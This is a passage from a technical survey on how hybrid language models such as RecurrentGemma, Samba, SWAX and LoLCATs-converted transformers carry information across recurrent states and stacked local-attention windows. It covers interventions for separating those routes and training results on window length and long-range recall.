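Models can also make such links without convolutions. On a second task, where related tokens were at varying distances in a tree structure, a Mamba model without convolutions learned a two-layer induction mechanism and gave the right answer a probability of 93%. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) also cites work by Okpekpe and Orvieto in which better-tuned learning rates recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. Some of the apparent need for convolution may therefore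 come from how hard the models are to train.

Griffin's convolution is the same length as Mamba's default, so it may associate tokens in the same way. Anyone who reads a token's column in $\tilde\alpha$ as the contribution of that token alone would miss this, which is a good reason to include $M$ in the map. Arora and colleagues' result doesn't extend to Griffin's retrieval step, because Griffin, unlike Mamba, can't read its state with a query.

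### Why the map is not a circuit diagram

RecurrentGemma-2B has 80 attention patterns, one for each of ten heads in eight layers, and 46,080 recurrent maps, one for each channel of every recurrent layer. Mamba also has a map for each channel, and *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) averages them within each layer. Mamba's maps differ little between channels because the key and query vectors, which all channels in a layer share, dominate them. In Griffin, which has no such shared vectors, a channel that fades within ten tokens has a very different map from one that lasts for thousands, so their average describes neither channel.

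An attention head also chooses where to look, and a Griffin channel has no way to do this. Compare two source tokens, $j$ and a later one $m$, in the same row of $\tilde\alpha$. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{\tilde\alpha_{tj}}{\tilde\alpha_{tm}} = \frac{i_j\sqrt{1-a_j^2}}{i_m\sqrt{1-a_m^2}}\;\prod_{k=j+1}^{m} a_k ,$$

and the destination $t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Once the model has read token $m$, nothing that comes later can change the balance between the two within that channel. The destination can only turn the whole mixture up or down with its output gate. If earlier layers had sent names to some channels and dates to others, the destination could favour the names by opening the right channels, but the sorting has to happen when the tokens arrive.

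Mamba-2 does allow a choice at the destination. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write its update with a query, a key and a value, as in attention. In Mamba's usual notation the query is $C_t$ and the key is $B_s$, and the weight of source $s$ at destination $t$ is

$$(C_t \cdot B_s)\prod_{k=s+1}^{t}\gamma_k ,$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the fraction that a whole head keeps at token $k$. The destination's query can therefore favour one source over another, and a row of this table shows what it selected, much as a row of attention weights does. Being able to select doesn't guarantee good recall, though. The original Mamba also has $C$ and $B$, yet *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reports that Mamba-2 did significantly better at associative recall even with a state of the same size.

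In both designs, a weight depends on every token between source and destination. Softmax attention has a weaker form of this dependence, because a new token that attracts attention reduces the share of all the others. In Griffin, a token that opens the recurrence gate fades everything before it in that channel, for every later destination. The weight between a name and a question may therefore be small because an unrelated paragraph, hundreds of tokens after the name, faded the state.

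Because the gates depend on the input, the map is exact for the prompt that produced it but may be wrong for an edited one. In the three-token example, if we ignore the convolution and set every $x_j$ to 1, the final state is $0.384 + 0.18 + 0.8 = 1.364$. If we then replace the second token with one for which $x_2 = 0$, the recorded map predicts a drop of 0.18. But if the new token also opens the recurrence gate wider, so that $a_2$ is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the first token's weight falls to 0.288 and the final state is 1.088, a drop of 0.276. The extra 0.096, more than a third of the drop, comes from the unedited first token.

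In the real model, the convolution also changes the inputs at the three tokens after the edit, which changes their gates. In higher layers, the edit can change the gates at every later token. An attention pattern has the same weakness because it also comes from a single run. So testing whether a token matters still requires editing the prompt or the model and rerunning the model.

### From token 100 to token 5,000

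Suppose RecurrentGemma-2B reads a text with a door code at token 100 and a question about the code at token 5,000. The model's local attention window covers 2,048 tokens, including the current one, so token 5,000 cannot attend to anything before token 2,953.

The state of any of the 18 recurrent layers can carry the code to token 5,000. The code enters near token 100, stays in some of the layer's channels, and reaches the residual stream when the question opens their output gates. The weight formula shows roughly how strong it would be by then. Suppose a slow channel keeps at least 0.999 of its content at each token, its input and recurrence gates are fully open at token 100, and its recurrence gate averages 0.1 from then on. The code enters with a weight of 0.045, and 61% of that is left at token 5,000, which is about 0.027. In a channel that keeps at least 0.99 per token instead, less than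 1% would be left.

The code can also travel along the stacked-window path. This takes at least three hops, because the distance is 4,900 tokens and each attention layer can cover at most 2,047. For example, token 2,000 could copy the code from token 100 in one attention layer, token 4,000 could copy it from token 2,000 in a higher layer, and the question could retrieve it from token 4,000 in a still higher one. The tokens that relay the code have to attend to it long before the question appears.

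The third possibility is a mixture of recurrence and attention, which can take many forms. A recurrent layer might carry the code to token 3,500 and add it to the residual stream there, where a higher attention layer can read it. The attention pattern would then show an arrow from the question to token 3,500, which may be an ordinary word in an unrelated sentence. The arrow would accurately show the last step but none of the earlier ones. Or attention could collect the code and its label at token 150, and a higher recurrent layer could carry the result the rest of the way. The only constraint is that each step must happen in a higher layer than the one before it.

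### The reach of stacked windows

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) adds up the reach of each layer to show that information can travel at most $L(W-1)$ tokens through $L$ attention layers with a window of $W$ tokens, including the current one. For RecurrentGemma-2B, this is $8 \times 2{,}047 = 16{,}376$ tokens. The convolutions add up to three tokens per recurrent layer, or 54 in all. The question at token 5,000 is well within that range.

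In 2025 Guangxuan Xiao argued, in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, that the useful reach is only proportional to $W$, however many layers a model has. *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that apply the same layers several times, goes through the reasoning. It treats the output of each layer as a mixture in which the share $\alpha$ comes from the token's own residual stream and $1-\alpha$ from attention, with $\alpha$ typically between 0.9 and 0.99. To come from a distance $d$, information must pass through attention at least $d/W$ times, rounded up, and each pass multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. Its influence is therefore at most

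$$C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W\rceil}$$

for some constant $C$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, and counting anything below 1% as negligible, the useful reach comes to about 1.5 windows, or some 3,100 tokens in RecurrentGemma. Three hops would leave $0.05^3$, about one part in 8,000.

The constant hides some of the effect of depth. Three hops can use any three of the eight attention layers, and the 56 possible combinations together account for about 0.5% of the final mixture. With 32 attention layers, the figure would be 14%. Useful reach should therefore grow slowly with depth, and *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes it as growing less than proportionally to the number of layers. Even so, most three-hop paths in this example would not reach token 100.

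A more serious objection is that the argument assumes attention spreads evenly over the window, so that each token contributes very little to an average over thousands. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token and add a large vector to the residual stream, so a model that has learned to relay a fact might lose very little at each hop. The argument therefore applies only to information that no head singles out.

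DeLise and Cromelin's experiments suggest that some models learn to relay. They took five language models without recurrent layers and limited the attention cache to the last 512 tokens. Each prompt introduced a secret code, continued with filler, and ended by asking for the code. They scored the model's choice among four candidates. As a control, they had the models process only the last 512 tokens from scratch. When the code came before those tokens, the controls scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

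When the code's own entry had just left the cache, the two Qwen2.5 models scored 32% and 47%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97%, and Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer 100%. Since these models have no recurrent state, information about the code must have passed to later tokens while it was still in reach. In a version with a longer introduction, the code was up to ten tokens past the edge of the window. At that distance, Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96%, but Llama fell to 56%.

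In a harder version, the prompt first said that the secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code then came after up to 1,024 tokens of filler, twice the length of the cache. While the code was still in the cache, Mistral and Glimmer stayed highly accurate even when the filler was longer than a full window, so the instruction had reached the code through at least one relay. When the code had also left the cache, by up to 256 tokens, Glimmer averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, and the other three models were close to guessing.

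Mistral and Glimmer are also the two models whose designs include sliding windows. That fits the idea that models learn to relay information when they are trained with windows, although the five models differ in many other ways. The task also makes relaying easy, because the model is told that the code is important and only has to choose among four answers. RecurrentGemma trained with windows from the start, but its recurrent layers could also carry distant information, so there was less need for its attention layers to learn to relay it.

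### Everything the model keeps of the past

Checking paths one at a time is impractical because there are so many possible mixtures. It is easier to pick a point in the text and examine what information crosses it.

Suppose the model has just processed token 2,500. For token 2,501, it starts from a learned vector that depends only on that token. From earlier positions, a recurrent layer uses only its state and its last three convolution inputs, an attention layer uses only the keys and values still in its window, and a feed-forward layer uses nothing. So the recurrent states, convolution inputs and attention cache, together with the new token and its position number, determine the result at every layer. They also determine the updated states, convolution inputs and cache, so the same reasoning applies to every later token.

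These stored values therefore contain everything from the text so far that can affect how the model continues it. If two different texts of the same length produced exactly the same values, the model would continue both in the same way.

*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) defines a recurrent layer as any layer that computes its new state from its old state and the current input. It counts sliding-window attention as recurrent, with the contents of the window as its state, so by this definition the whole of Griffin is a recurrent network. The paper also uses the idea in a proof about hybrids with one full-attention layer. In the proof, one party processes part of the input and passes on only the states of the recurrent layers, which are enough for another party to continue those layers' computation.

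At token 2,500, the door code's own keys and values have already left the window. Anything the model still has of the code must be in the recurrent states or in the keys and values of tokens that picked it up on the way. (The convolution inputs could hold a copy too, but only for three more tokens.)

### Interventions that separate the routes

This division allows two interventions. One stops all tokens after 2,500 from attending to token 2,500 or earlier tokens, while the recurrent states continue as usual. The other sets the recurrent states and convolution inputs to zero at that point and leaves the attention cache unchanged.

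The cut should be more than one window after the code, so that attention can't read the original directly, and more than one window before the question, so that the model has a full window of undisturbed text when it answers. In this example, any point between about token 2,150 and token 2,950 works. If the code and the question were less than two windows apart, no cut could meet both conditions.

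| Attention blocked at the cut | State reset at the cut | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer survives | Answer fails | The state carries the code across the cut |
| Answer fails | Answer survives | The stacked windows carry it across |
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Either route is enough |
| Answer fails | Answer fails | The model needs both, or the interventions broke something else |

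Applying both interventions at once should remove all information about the code. If the model still answers correctly, it is guessing or the intervention has a bug.

A single cut only shows how the code crossed that point. If the answer survives when attention is blocked there, attention may still have carried the code from token 100 to token 2,000, and the recurrent state only from there. Similarly, if the answer survives a reset of the recurrent state, recurrence may still have helped carry the code. A recurrent layer could carry it to token 2,400 and add it to the residual stream, which would put it in the keys and values of higher attention layers. Token 2,600 could then read it from the cache, even though the investigator cleared the state at token 2,500.

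Shortening the attention window throughout the text can prevent stacked windows from covering the whole distance. With a 600-token window, eight attention layers reach at most $8 \times 599 = 4{,}792$ tokens. The convolutions add 54, for a total of 4,846, which is still short of 4,900. A correct answer would then have to depend on a recurrent state for at least part of the distance. Conversely, resetting the recurrent states every few hundred tokens limits how far they can carry information in one step. Qiao and colleagues applied similar restrictions to small global hybrids, limiting the reach of either the attention layers or the recurrent layers to about 2,048 tokens.

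A failure is weaker evidence that the model needed the blocked route when the intervention changes more of the computation. A model that has never processed an empty state in the middle of a text may do badly for reasons unrelated to the door code, just as zeroing the first recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 ruined its predictions in general. A sensible control is to make the same cut in a text where the answer appears shortly before the question. If the model fails there too, the cut has damaged more than the route. Successes are easier to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly with a route blocked didn't need that route at the cut.

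### Transplanting a state

Transplants avoid the empty state, since they replace the model's values with ones from another real prompt. In a transformer, an investigator can transplant the residual stream at the position of a single token, or that token's key and value in one layer, and leave the entries of all other tokens as they were. A recurrent state has no separate entries. Putting the state from prompt A into a run on prompt B replaces

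$$\sum_{j\le t}\tilde\alpha^{B}_{tj}\,x^{B}_j \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{j\le t}\tilde\alpha^{A}_{tj}\,x^{A}_j ,$$

which is the layer's entire history up to that point. If the model then gives A's door code, the state carried something that determines the answer. It might be the code, but it could also be the topic of A, its language or the format of its questions, any of which might steer the model towards a different passage still in the window. Matrix states have the same problem, since a swap replaces all the keys and values together.

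Using two prompts that differ only in the code rules out most of these alternatives. The rest of the text is the same in both prompts, but its summed contribution to the state is not exactly the same. Changing the code can change the gates at token 100, and therefore how much everything before it fades. Above the first layer, later tokens may also have picked up the code through attention or a lower recurrent layer and written it into the state again.

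The implicit map allows a finer intervention, in which an investigator uses the recorded gates to calculate what token 100 contributed to each channel, $\tilde\alpha_{t,100}\,x_{100}$, and subtracts only that from the state. In the three-token example, subtracting the first token's contribution would lower the final state from 1.364 to 0.98 and leave the other two contributions in place. In the real model, the convolution also spreads the code over the next three inputs, so the calculation has to use $\tilde\alpha M$ and cover every token of the code. Even then, the subtraction removes only what those tokens wrote directly to that layer. Copies that later tokens wrote remain in the state, and they are one possible explanation if the model still gives the right code.

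## Samba and SWAX: how window length shapes long-range memory

Griffin's poor retrieval beyond its window could come from its small recurrent state or from training that seldom requires distant facts. Samba, from Microsoft, and SWAX, from Meta, help separate these explanations. Both combine local attention with much larger recurrent states than Griffin's, yet after ordinary training with a 2,048-token window they also retrieve distant information poorly. Extra training on retrieval helps Samba, and SWAX retrieves far better when trained with a shorter window.

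### Samba's larger state

The model in *SAMBA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats a pattern of four layers: Mamba, feed-forward, local attention with a window of 2,048 tokens, and feed-forward again. The 1.7-billion-parameter version repeats the pattern 12 times, and the largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, 16 times.

Griffin keeps one number per channel, while Samba's Mamba layers keep 16. Write $z_n$ for the $n$-th of these and $u$ for the channel's input, which has already passed through a four-token convolution. Leaving out a term that depends only on the current input, the layer computes

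$$z_{n,t} = e^{-\lambda_n \Delta_t}\,z_{n,t-1} + \Delta_t\,B_{n,t}\,u_t, \qquad y_t = \sum_{n=1}^{16} C_{n,t}\,z_{n,t}.$$

All channels in a layer share the key $B_t$ and the query $C_t$, each of which has 16 numbers. The rates $\lambda_n$ are learned in training and then stay fixed. Each channel has its own step size $\Delta_t$, which depends on the current token. When $\Delta_t$ is near 0, the channel keeps its old content and adds almost nothing from the token. A larger step size makes the old content fade and adds more of the new token.

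With 4,096 channels in each of its 12 Mamba layers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model has a recurrent state of

$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 786{,}432 \text{ numbers,}$$

about 17 times the state of RecurrentGemma-2B. The attention cache is still 16 times larger than the state when the window is full, but in RecurrentGemma-2B it is 182 times larger. Unlike Griffin's layers, Samba's can also read their state with a query, but a key of 16 numbers leaves room for only 16 perpendicular keys.

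Ren and colleagues chose local attention partly because full attention extrapolated badly. At the training length of 4,096 tokens, a Mamba model with two full-attention layers matched Samba's perplexity of 10.06. At 16,384 tokens, that model's perplexity rose to 13.57, while Samba's fell to 9.57. They also trained on sequences only twice as long as the attention window. In tests on a model with only local attention, longer training sequences had worsened perplexity, which they attributed to having fewer sequences per batch.

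Samba's Mamba layers probably help ordinary prediction mostly by carrying information from the last few thousand tokens, even though the model's perplexity on mathematical texts kept improving up to a million tokens. Samba was compared with a version that had feed-forward layers in place of the Mamba layers, so only local attention could move information between tokens. At about 420 million parameters, Samba's perplexity was 8.1% lower than this version's at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, it was just over 6% lower at all three lengths. If the Mamba layers had supplied much information from more than a few thousand tokens back, Samba's advantage should have grown with the length of the text.

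### Passkeys and phonebooks

The passkey test is a needle test in which the needle is a random five-digit number. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Samba on this task for 500 steps, using documents of 4,096 tokens, and tested it on documents of up to 256,000 tokens. For comparison, they did the same with a Mistral-style model with 24 local-attention layers, the same window length as Samba and no recurrent layers.

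Samba's retrieval was nearly perfect after 150 steps of fine-tuning, even in the longest documents, while the Mistral-style model stayed at around 30%. The fine-tuning was more substantial than the step count suggests, because each step used 2,048 documents. Samba had therefore trained on about 300,000 examples, or 1.3 billion tokens, by step 150. The full 500 steps were about 2% of the length of the model's pretraining.

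Both models reached nearly zero loss on the fine-tuning documents, although about half of the passkeys were outside the window by the time of the question. The Mistral-style model must therefore have learned to relay them through at least one intermediate token. The test combined seven document lengths with 11 passkey positions, and a model that could reach back 4,096 tokens and no further would succeed on 25 of those 77 combinations, or 32%. The Mistral-style model's score fits this limit, so it had apparently learned the relay that its training documents required but could not extend it.

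Samba's 12 attention layers have a nominal reach of $12 \times 2{,}047 = 24{,}564$ tokens, and the convolutions add only 36. In a document of 256,000 tokens, ten of the 11 passkey positions are further than that from the question. Relays alone can't have carried the passkey from those positions, so the Mamba state must have carried it for at least part of the distance.

Before fine-tuning, however, Samba did no better on passkeys than the Mistral-style model. Its recurrent state was large enough to hold a five-digit number, and it used that state for other purposes, but it had not learned during pretraining to carry a passkey over long distances.

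For the phonebook task, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter Samba for 100 steps, again with sequences of 4,096 tokens. They tested it on phonebooks of 20 to 480 entries, or up to 8,400 tokens. Within the training length, Samba came close to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which has full attention. Beyond that length, it did better than every other model in the comparison. Griffin, which had no special training for the task, began to fail when the phonebooks reached the length of its window.

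The phonebook result is weaker evidence about the recurrent state than the passkey result is. The stacked windows of the larger Samba's 16 attention layers have a nominal reach of 32,752 tokens, so they could in principle have covered the whole list.

Ren and colleagues also gave the phonebook test to the model they had fine-tuned on passkeys, and it could not recall numbers from beyond its attention window. A likely reason is that a passkey is recognisable as soon as it appears, whereas nothing marks the phonebook entry that will later be queried. The fine-tuning had taught the model to keep one kind of marked number but had not given it a general ability to retrieve from the state.

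### What Samba's layers specialise in

To compare the roles of attention and Mamba layers, Ren and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when weights are concentrated on a few tokens and high when they are spread evenly. With 100 tokens, it ranges from 0, when one token has all the weight, to about 4.6, when all tokens have equal weight. They computed it for the attention weights and for Mamba's step sizes $\Delta_t$, after scaling each channel's step sizes to add up to 1 over the text. Low entropy in a Mamba layer therefore means that the layer takes in a few tokens strongly and little from the rest.

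The Samba paper measured entropy on 100 samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Samba's attention layers, entropy was low in the middle of the model and higher near the bottom and top, and it varied more from layer to layer than in the Mistral-style model. The paper suggests that the middle attention layers retrieve information precisely and the outer ones gather it more broadly. Samba's middle Mamba layers also had higher entropy than those of a similar model without attention. The paper interprets this as a sign that attention takes over retrieval, so the Mamba layers no longer need to pick out individual tokens and can model the recurrent structure of the text.

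Benchmark results are consistent with the first half of this account. On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a given passage, a model with Mamba and feed-forward layers scored 63.9, the Mistral-style model 72.8, and Samba 77.6. Attention seems to matter most for looking things up within the window. There is less evidence that the Mamba layers make a distinct contribution of their own. Samba scored 69.6 on GSM8K, compared with 51.5 for a transformer trained on the same data, and Ren and colleagues conjecture that the recurrent states help with the arithmetic, but benchmark scores don't show which layers do the calculation.

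A more basic limit of the entropy measurements is that a school mathematics problem fits easily inside the 2,048-token window, so attention can reach all of it. The layers might divide the work quite differently when a fact has left the window. Entropy also measures only how widely a layer draws on its inputs. Testing whether the selected tokens affect the answer would require an ablation or a transplant.

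### SWAX with five different windows

Samba used a 2,048-token window throughout, so its results can't show how a different window would have affected the recurrent layers. Cabannes and colleagues varied the window and kept the rest of the design fixed.

SWAX alternates xLSTM layers with local-attention layers, and a feed-forward layer follows each. The xLSTM layers have a matrix state and gates that control how the state fades and how the layer writes to it and reads from it. A 1.4-billion-parameter SWAX has 12 layers of each kind. Cabannes and colleagues trained five such models, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens, on 150 billion tokens of mostly web pages and code. The training sequences had 16,384 tokens. The researchers measured perplexity on code because their code files were on average ten times as long as their web pages.

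| Window | Nominal reach of 12 attention layers | Perplexity | Average on short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,524 | 2.551 | 39.8 |
| 256 | 3,060 | 2.540 | 40.6 |
| 512 | 6,132 | 2.546 | 40.7 |
| 1,024 | 12,276 | 2.538 | 40.5 |
| 2,048 | 24,564 | 2.523 | 40.9 |

By these measures, the 2,048-token window performs best, but only slightly. The longest and shortest windows differ in perplexity by about 0.011 nats per token. De and colleagues also found that longer windows gave lower perplexity when they designed Griffin.

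Needle tests reverse the ranking. Cabannes and colleagues ran the needle tests in RULER, a standard benchmark, at lengths from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. With a single needle at the longest length, the models with windows of 128, 256 and 512 tokens found it about 30% of the time, and the model with a 2,048-token window almost never did. Some of the other tests added distracting needles or asked for several values at once. Averaged over all tests and lengths, the 128-token model scored highest of the five, at about 34%, compared with about 18% for the 2,048-token model.

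All five models have the same xLSTM layers, so state size can't explain this. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) proves that a hybrid with only fixed windows and fixed-size states can't maintain strong recall as texts keep growing. But that limit applies to all five models, and a single needle takes up very little room. The 2,048-token model does worse despite its larger attention cache.

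### Why a long window weakens the recurrent layers

Cabannes and colleagues propose that the cause is how window length affects what the xLSTM layers learn during training. Most of the earlier text that helps to predict the next token is fairly recent. With a 2,048-token window, attention can read nearly all of it directly and more precisely than the xLSTM state can store it, so the xLSTM layers get little training in carrying information over long distances. With a 128-token window, attention can't reach many of the useful tokens, so the xLSTM layers have to learn to carry that information.

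The arithmetic of training shows why a good local route can starve another route. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is $-\log p$, and if $s$ is the score of the correct token before softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p).$$

Suppose the next token is a function name that last appeared 1,000 tokens ago. In training, the loss gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude exactly $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. If the attention window includes the earlier occurrence and attention raises $p$ to 0.95, the magnitude is only 0.05. If the window is too short and the rest of the model raises $p$ to only 0.2, the magnitude is 0.8, sixteen times as large. This gradient propagates back to every layer that could improve the prediction, including the xLSTM layers. The probabilities in this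 example are invented.

Even the 2,048-token model was trained on sequences eight windows long, so some useful tokens must have lain outside its window. The explanation holds only if these tokens were too few, or too hard to exploit, to train the xLSTM layers well. Stacked attention windows may also have left those layers less to learn by relaying some of the distant information. The nominal reach of the stacked windows covers the entire training sequence in the 2,048-token model but less than a tenth of it in the 128-token model, although information doesn't travel reliably over that whole reach.

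Cabannes and colleagues tested the explanation by training a model with 2,048-token local attention and no xLSTM layers. If the hybrid with the same window had come to depend on attention, the two models should retrieve equally well, and they performed very similarly. With 128-token windows, the hybrid's results clearly differed from those of local attention alone. Samba fits the same pattern, since its base model, also with a 2,048-token window, retrieved passkeys no better than a model without Mamba layers.

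Two models can get similar scores while working in different ways. SWAX with a 2,048-token window might store distant facts in its xLSTM state and then fail to read them out. Resetting that state mid-prompt would test more directly whether the model uses it.

### Training with random windows

If the problem comes from training, it should be possible to keep the long window and change only how the model is trained. Enlarging the window after training doesn't work. When Cabannes and colleagues tested models with a longer window than the models were trained with, retrieval collapsed because attention had never learned to handle the larger distances.

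Cabannes and colleagues therefore varied the window at random during training. For each batch, the 1.4-billion-parameter model used a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens, with equal probability. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they raised the probability of the short window to 0.75. Both models used only the long window for the last 10% of training and for testing. They compare the method to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them.

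| Model | Training window | Perplexity | Short tasks | Needle tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 128 | 2.551 | 39.8 | about 34 |
| 1.4B | random | 2.502 | 40.8 | 34.6 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.9 | about 18 |
| 7B | 128 | 2.291 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| 7B | random | 2.272 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| 7B | 2,048 | 2.283 | 49.3 | 29.5 |

At both sizes, models trained with random windows had the best perplexity and retrieved at least as well as those trained with the short window. They kept nearly all of the long window's advantage on short tasks at 1.4 billion parameters and slightly exceeded it at 7 billion. This is the best evidence for the training explanation, because the model trained with random windows has the same layers and the same test-time window as the model trained with a fixed 2,048-token window. A long window during testing therefore can't be what damages retrieval.

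However, the gain depends on how often training uses the short window. At 7 billion parameters, using it for half of the batches barely helped, giving a needle score of 30.8%. The score was 37.7% with three quarters of the batches and 34.6% with nine tenths. None of these runs included the final phase, in which the window stays long. That phase improved performance on short tasks at both model sizes, but it lowered the smaller model's needle score from 36.6% to 34.6% and left the larger model's almost unchanged.

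The main finding is also weaker at 7 billion parameters, where the gap between the models with 128-token and 2,048-token windows shrinks from 16 points to about 5. A larger model may have enough capacity to train its recurrent layers even when it relies mostly on attention, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model without attention scored 37.2%, ahead of both hybrids with fixed windows and close to the one with random windows. It beat all three when the test asked for several needles at once. At 1.4 billion parameters, however, the 128-token hybrid had outperformed the xLSTM model. Cabannes and colleagues attributed that advantage to specialisation, in which attention handles nearby text and frees the xLSTM layers to model distant dependencies. If that is right, specialisation seems to matter less at the larger size, where a pure xLSTM model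 has 32 recurrent layers and the hybrid has only 16.

### Harder tests and other designs

The advantage of short windows is less clear on tasks that require more than finding a planted fact. Cabannes and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter models on LongBench, which includes summarisation and questions about long documents, and on BABILong, which requires reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. They also trained versions that used Gated DeltaNet instead of xLSTM.

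| Recurrent layer and test | 128 | Random | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, LongBench | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| xLSTM, BABILong | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, needle test with several questions | 40.6 | 40.9 | 28.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, LongBench | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, BABILong | 3.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

With xLSTM, random windows did best on both benchmarks, but the fixed long window beat the fixed short one. With Gated DeltaNet, short and random windows again improved needle retrieval, while the fixed long window did best on LongBench and BABILong. A model may need a long window to combine neighbouring sentences even if it carries distant facts in its state. But the scores are so low that small differences between them mean little. Random windows also did best with xLSTM on LongBench v2, scoring 27.3 compared with about 23 for either fixed window, but guessing would score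 25 on its four-choice questions.

Cabannes and colleagues found that longer windows also harmed retrieval in models that alternate local and full attention and have no recurrent layers. The training explanation extends to these models, because if local attention handles most dependencies, the full-attention layers get less training on distant ones. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), models of this kind with 128-token and 512-token windows performed about equally well on general benchmarks. After training on long texts, the 128-token version did better than a model with only full attention, while the 512-token version became much worse.

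*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports similar results for Samba's successor, SambaY, which adds a full-attention layer whose keys and values several later layers reuse. On phonebooks with 1,850 entries, larger windows did not consistently help, and SambaY did best with a window of 256 tokens. Replacing local attention with Mamba layers was much worse than shortening the window. The version with Mamba layers scored only 12.5%, while one with 128-token windows scored 78%. The paper suggests that a short window makes local patterns easier to learn and speeds up training. The explanation that Cabannes and colleagues give could also be true.

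Further training on longer texts may change which window length is best. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained hybrids of local and full attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on sequences of 32,768. Before the second stage, short windows worked better on texts longer than those in training. In the second stage, the models improved more when the window was enlarged. SWAX had no second stage, and most of its advantage appeared on texts longer than its training sequences, so its results indicate how a hybrid extrapolates after ordinary pretraining. A company that trains extensively on long texts might reasonably choose a different window.

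### The same layers with different routes

For circuit analysis, the most useful comparison is between the two 1.4-billion-parameter SWAX models that end up with a 2,048-token window. They have identical layers and used the same window for the last 15 billion tokens of training, yet one retrieves distant needles about twice as well as the other. Its earlier training with short windows evidently left a lasting difference in the weights.

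Suppose both models correctly output a door code from 5,000 tokens back. Stacked attention probably carried the code in the model that always had a long window, while the xLSTM state more likely carried it in the model trained with random window lengths. If so, blocking attention across a point midway between the code and the question should make the first model fail, and resetting the state at that point should make the second fail. If the interventions gave the same result in both models, that would be evidence against the training explanation.

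SWAX models trained with windows of up to 1,024 tokens lost little retrieval accuracy when Cabannes and colleagues halved the window at test time. A moderate reduction can therefore restrict the attention route without breaking the model, at least in this design. Enlarging the window is a poor intervention, because the resulting failure would come from attention over distances that were absent from training.

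A circuit found in one set of weights may not survive further training of the same model. Fine-tuning for 150 steps took Samba from retrieving passkeys about as well as a model without recurrent layers to retrieving them almost perfectly. Someone who studied only the base model could have correctly concluded that it did not carry passkeys in its Mamba state, but this would not have been true of the fine-tuned model.

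## Models that leave the recurrent route unused

Researchers have tested how much information a hybrid's recurrent route carries by disabling one route at a time. They have done this both in transformers that they converted into local hybrids and in global hybrids that had recurrent layers from the start. In both, the recurrent route carried much less than one would expect from the architecture.

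### Converting a transformer with LoLCATs

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, so some researchers take a finished transformer and replace its attention. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, introduced a cheap method of this kind. Each head keeps softmax attention for the 64 most recent tokens and uses linear attention for everything older. Leaving out a constant that keeps the exponentials in range, the head outputs

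$$\hat y_n = \frac{\gamma\sum_{i>n-64} e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}\;v_i \;+\; \phi_q(q_n)^\top H_n}{\gamma\sum_{i>n-64} e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d} \;+\; \phi_q(q_n)^\top z_n},$$

$$H_n=\sum_{j\le n-64}\phi_k(k_j)\,v_j^\top, \qquad z_n=\sum_{j\le n-64}\phi_k(k_j).$$

The feature maps $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are small learned layers whose outputs should have a dot product that approximates the exponential in softmax. $H_n$ is a matrix state, and $z_n$ tracks the total weight so the division gives a weighted average. When a token leaves the window, the model adds it to $H_n$ and $z_n$ and discards its key and value. A converted model is therefore a local hybrid, with local attention and a recurrent state in every layer.

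The conversion has two steps. The first freezes the original weights and trains only the feature maps and the mixing factor $\gamma$ to minimize the squared error between each new head's output and the original head's. The second replaces the old layers with the new ones and trains the model on next-token prediction with LoRA, which learns small corrections to the weight matrices. Together, the two steps use 40 million tokens, in sequences of 1,024.

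For Llama 3 8B, the state contains 16.8 million numbers ($32 \text{ layers} \times 32 \text{ heads} \times 128 \times 128$), about 364 times as many as the recurrent state of RecurrentGemma-2B. The conversion also looked successful on six standard benchmarks, where the converted model averaged 70.7, compared with 72.0 for the original. It scored lower only on MMLU, a set of exam questions, falling from 66.6 to 52.8.

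### Switching off one part at a time

In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) reimplemented LoLCATs, used it to convert two models, and switched off parts of every layer at test time. They ran the same test on a converted Llama 3.1 8B that LoLCATs' developers had published. The table gives the averages over the same six benchmarks.

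| Active part | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Published Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original full attention | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
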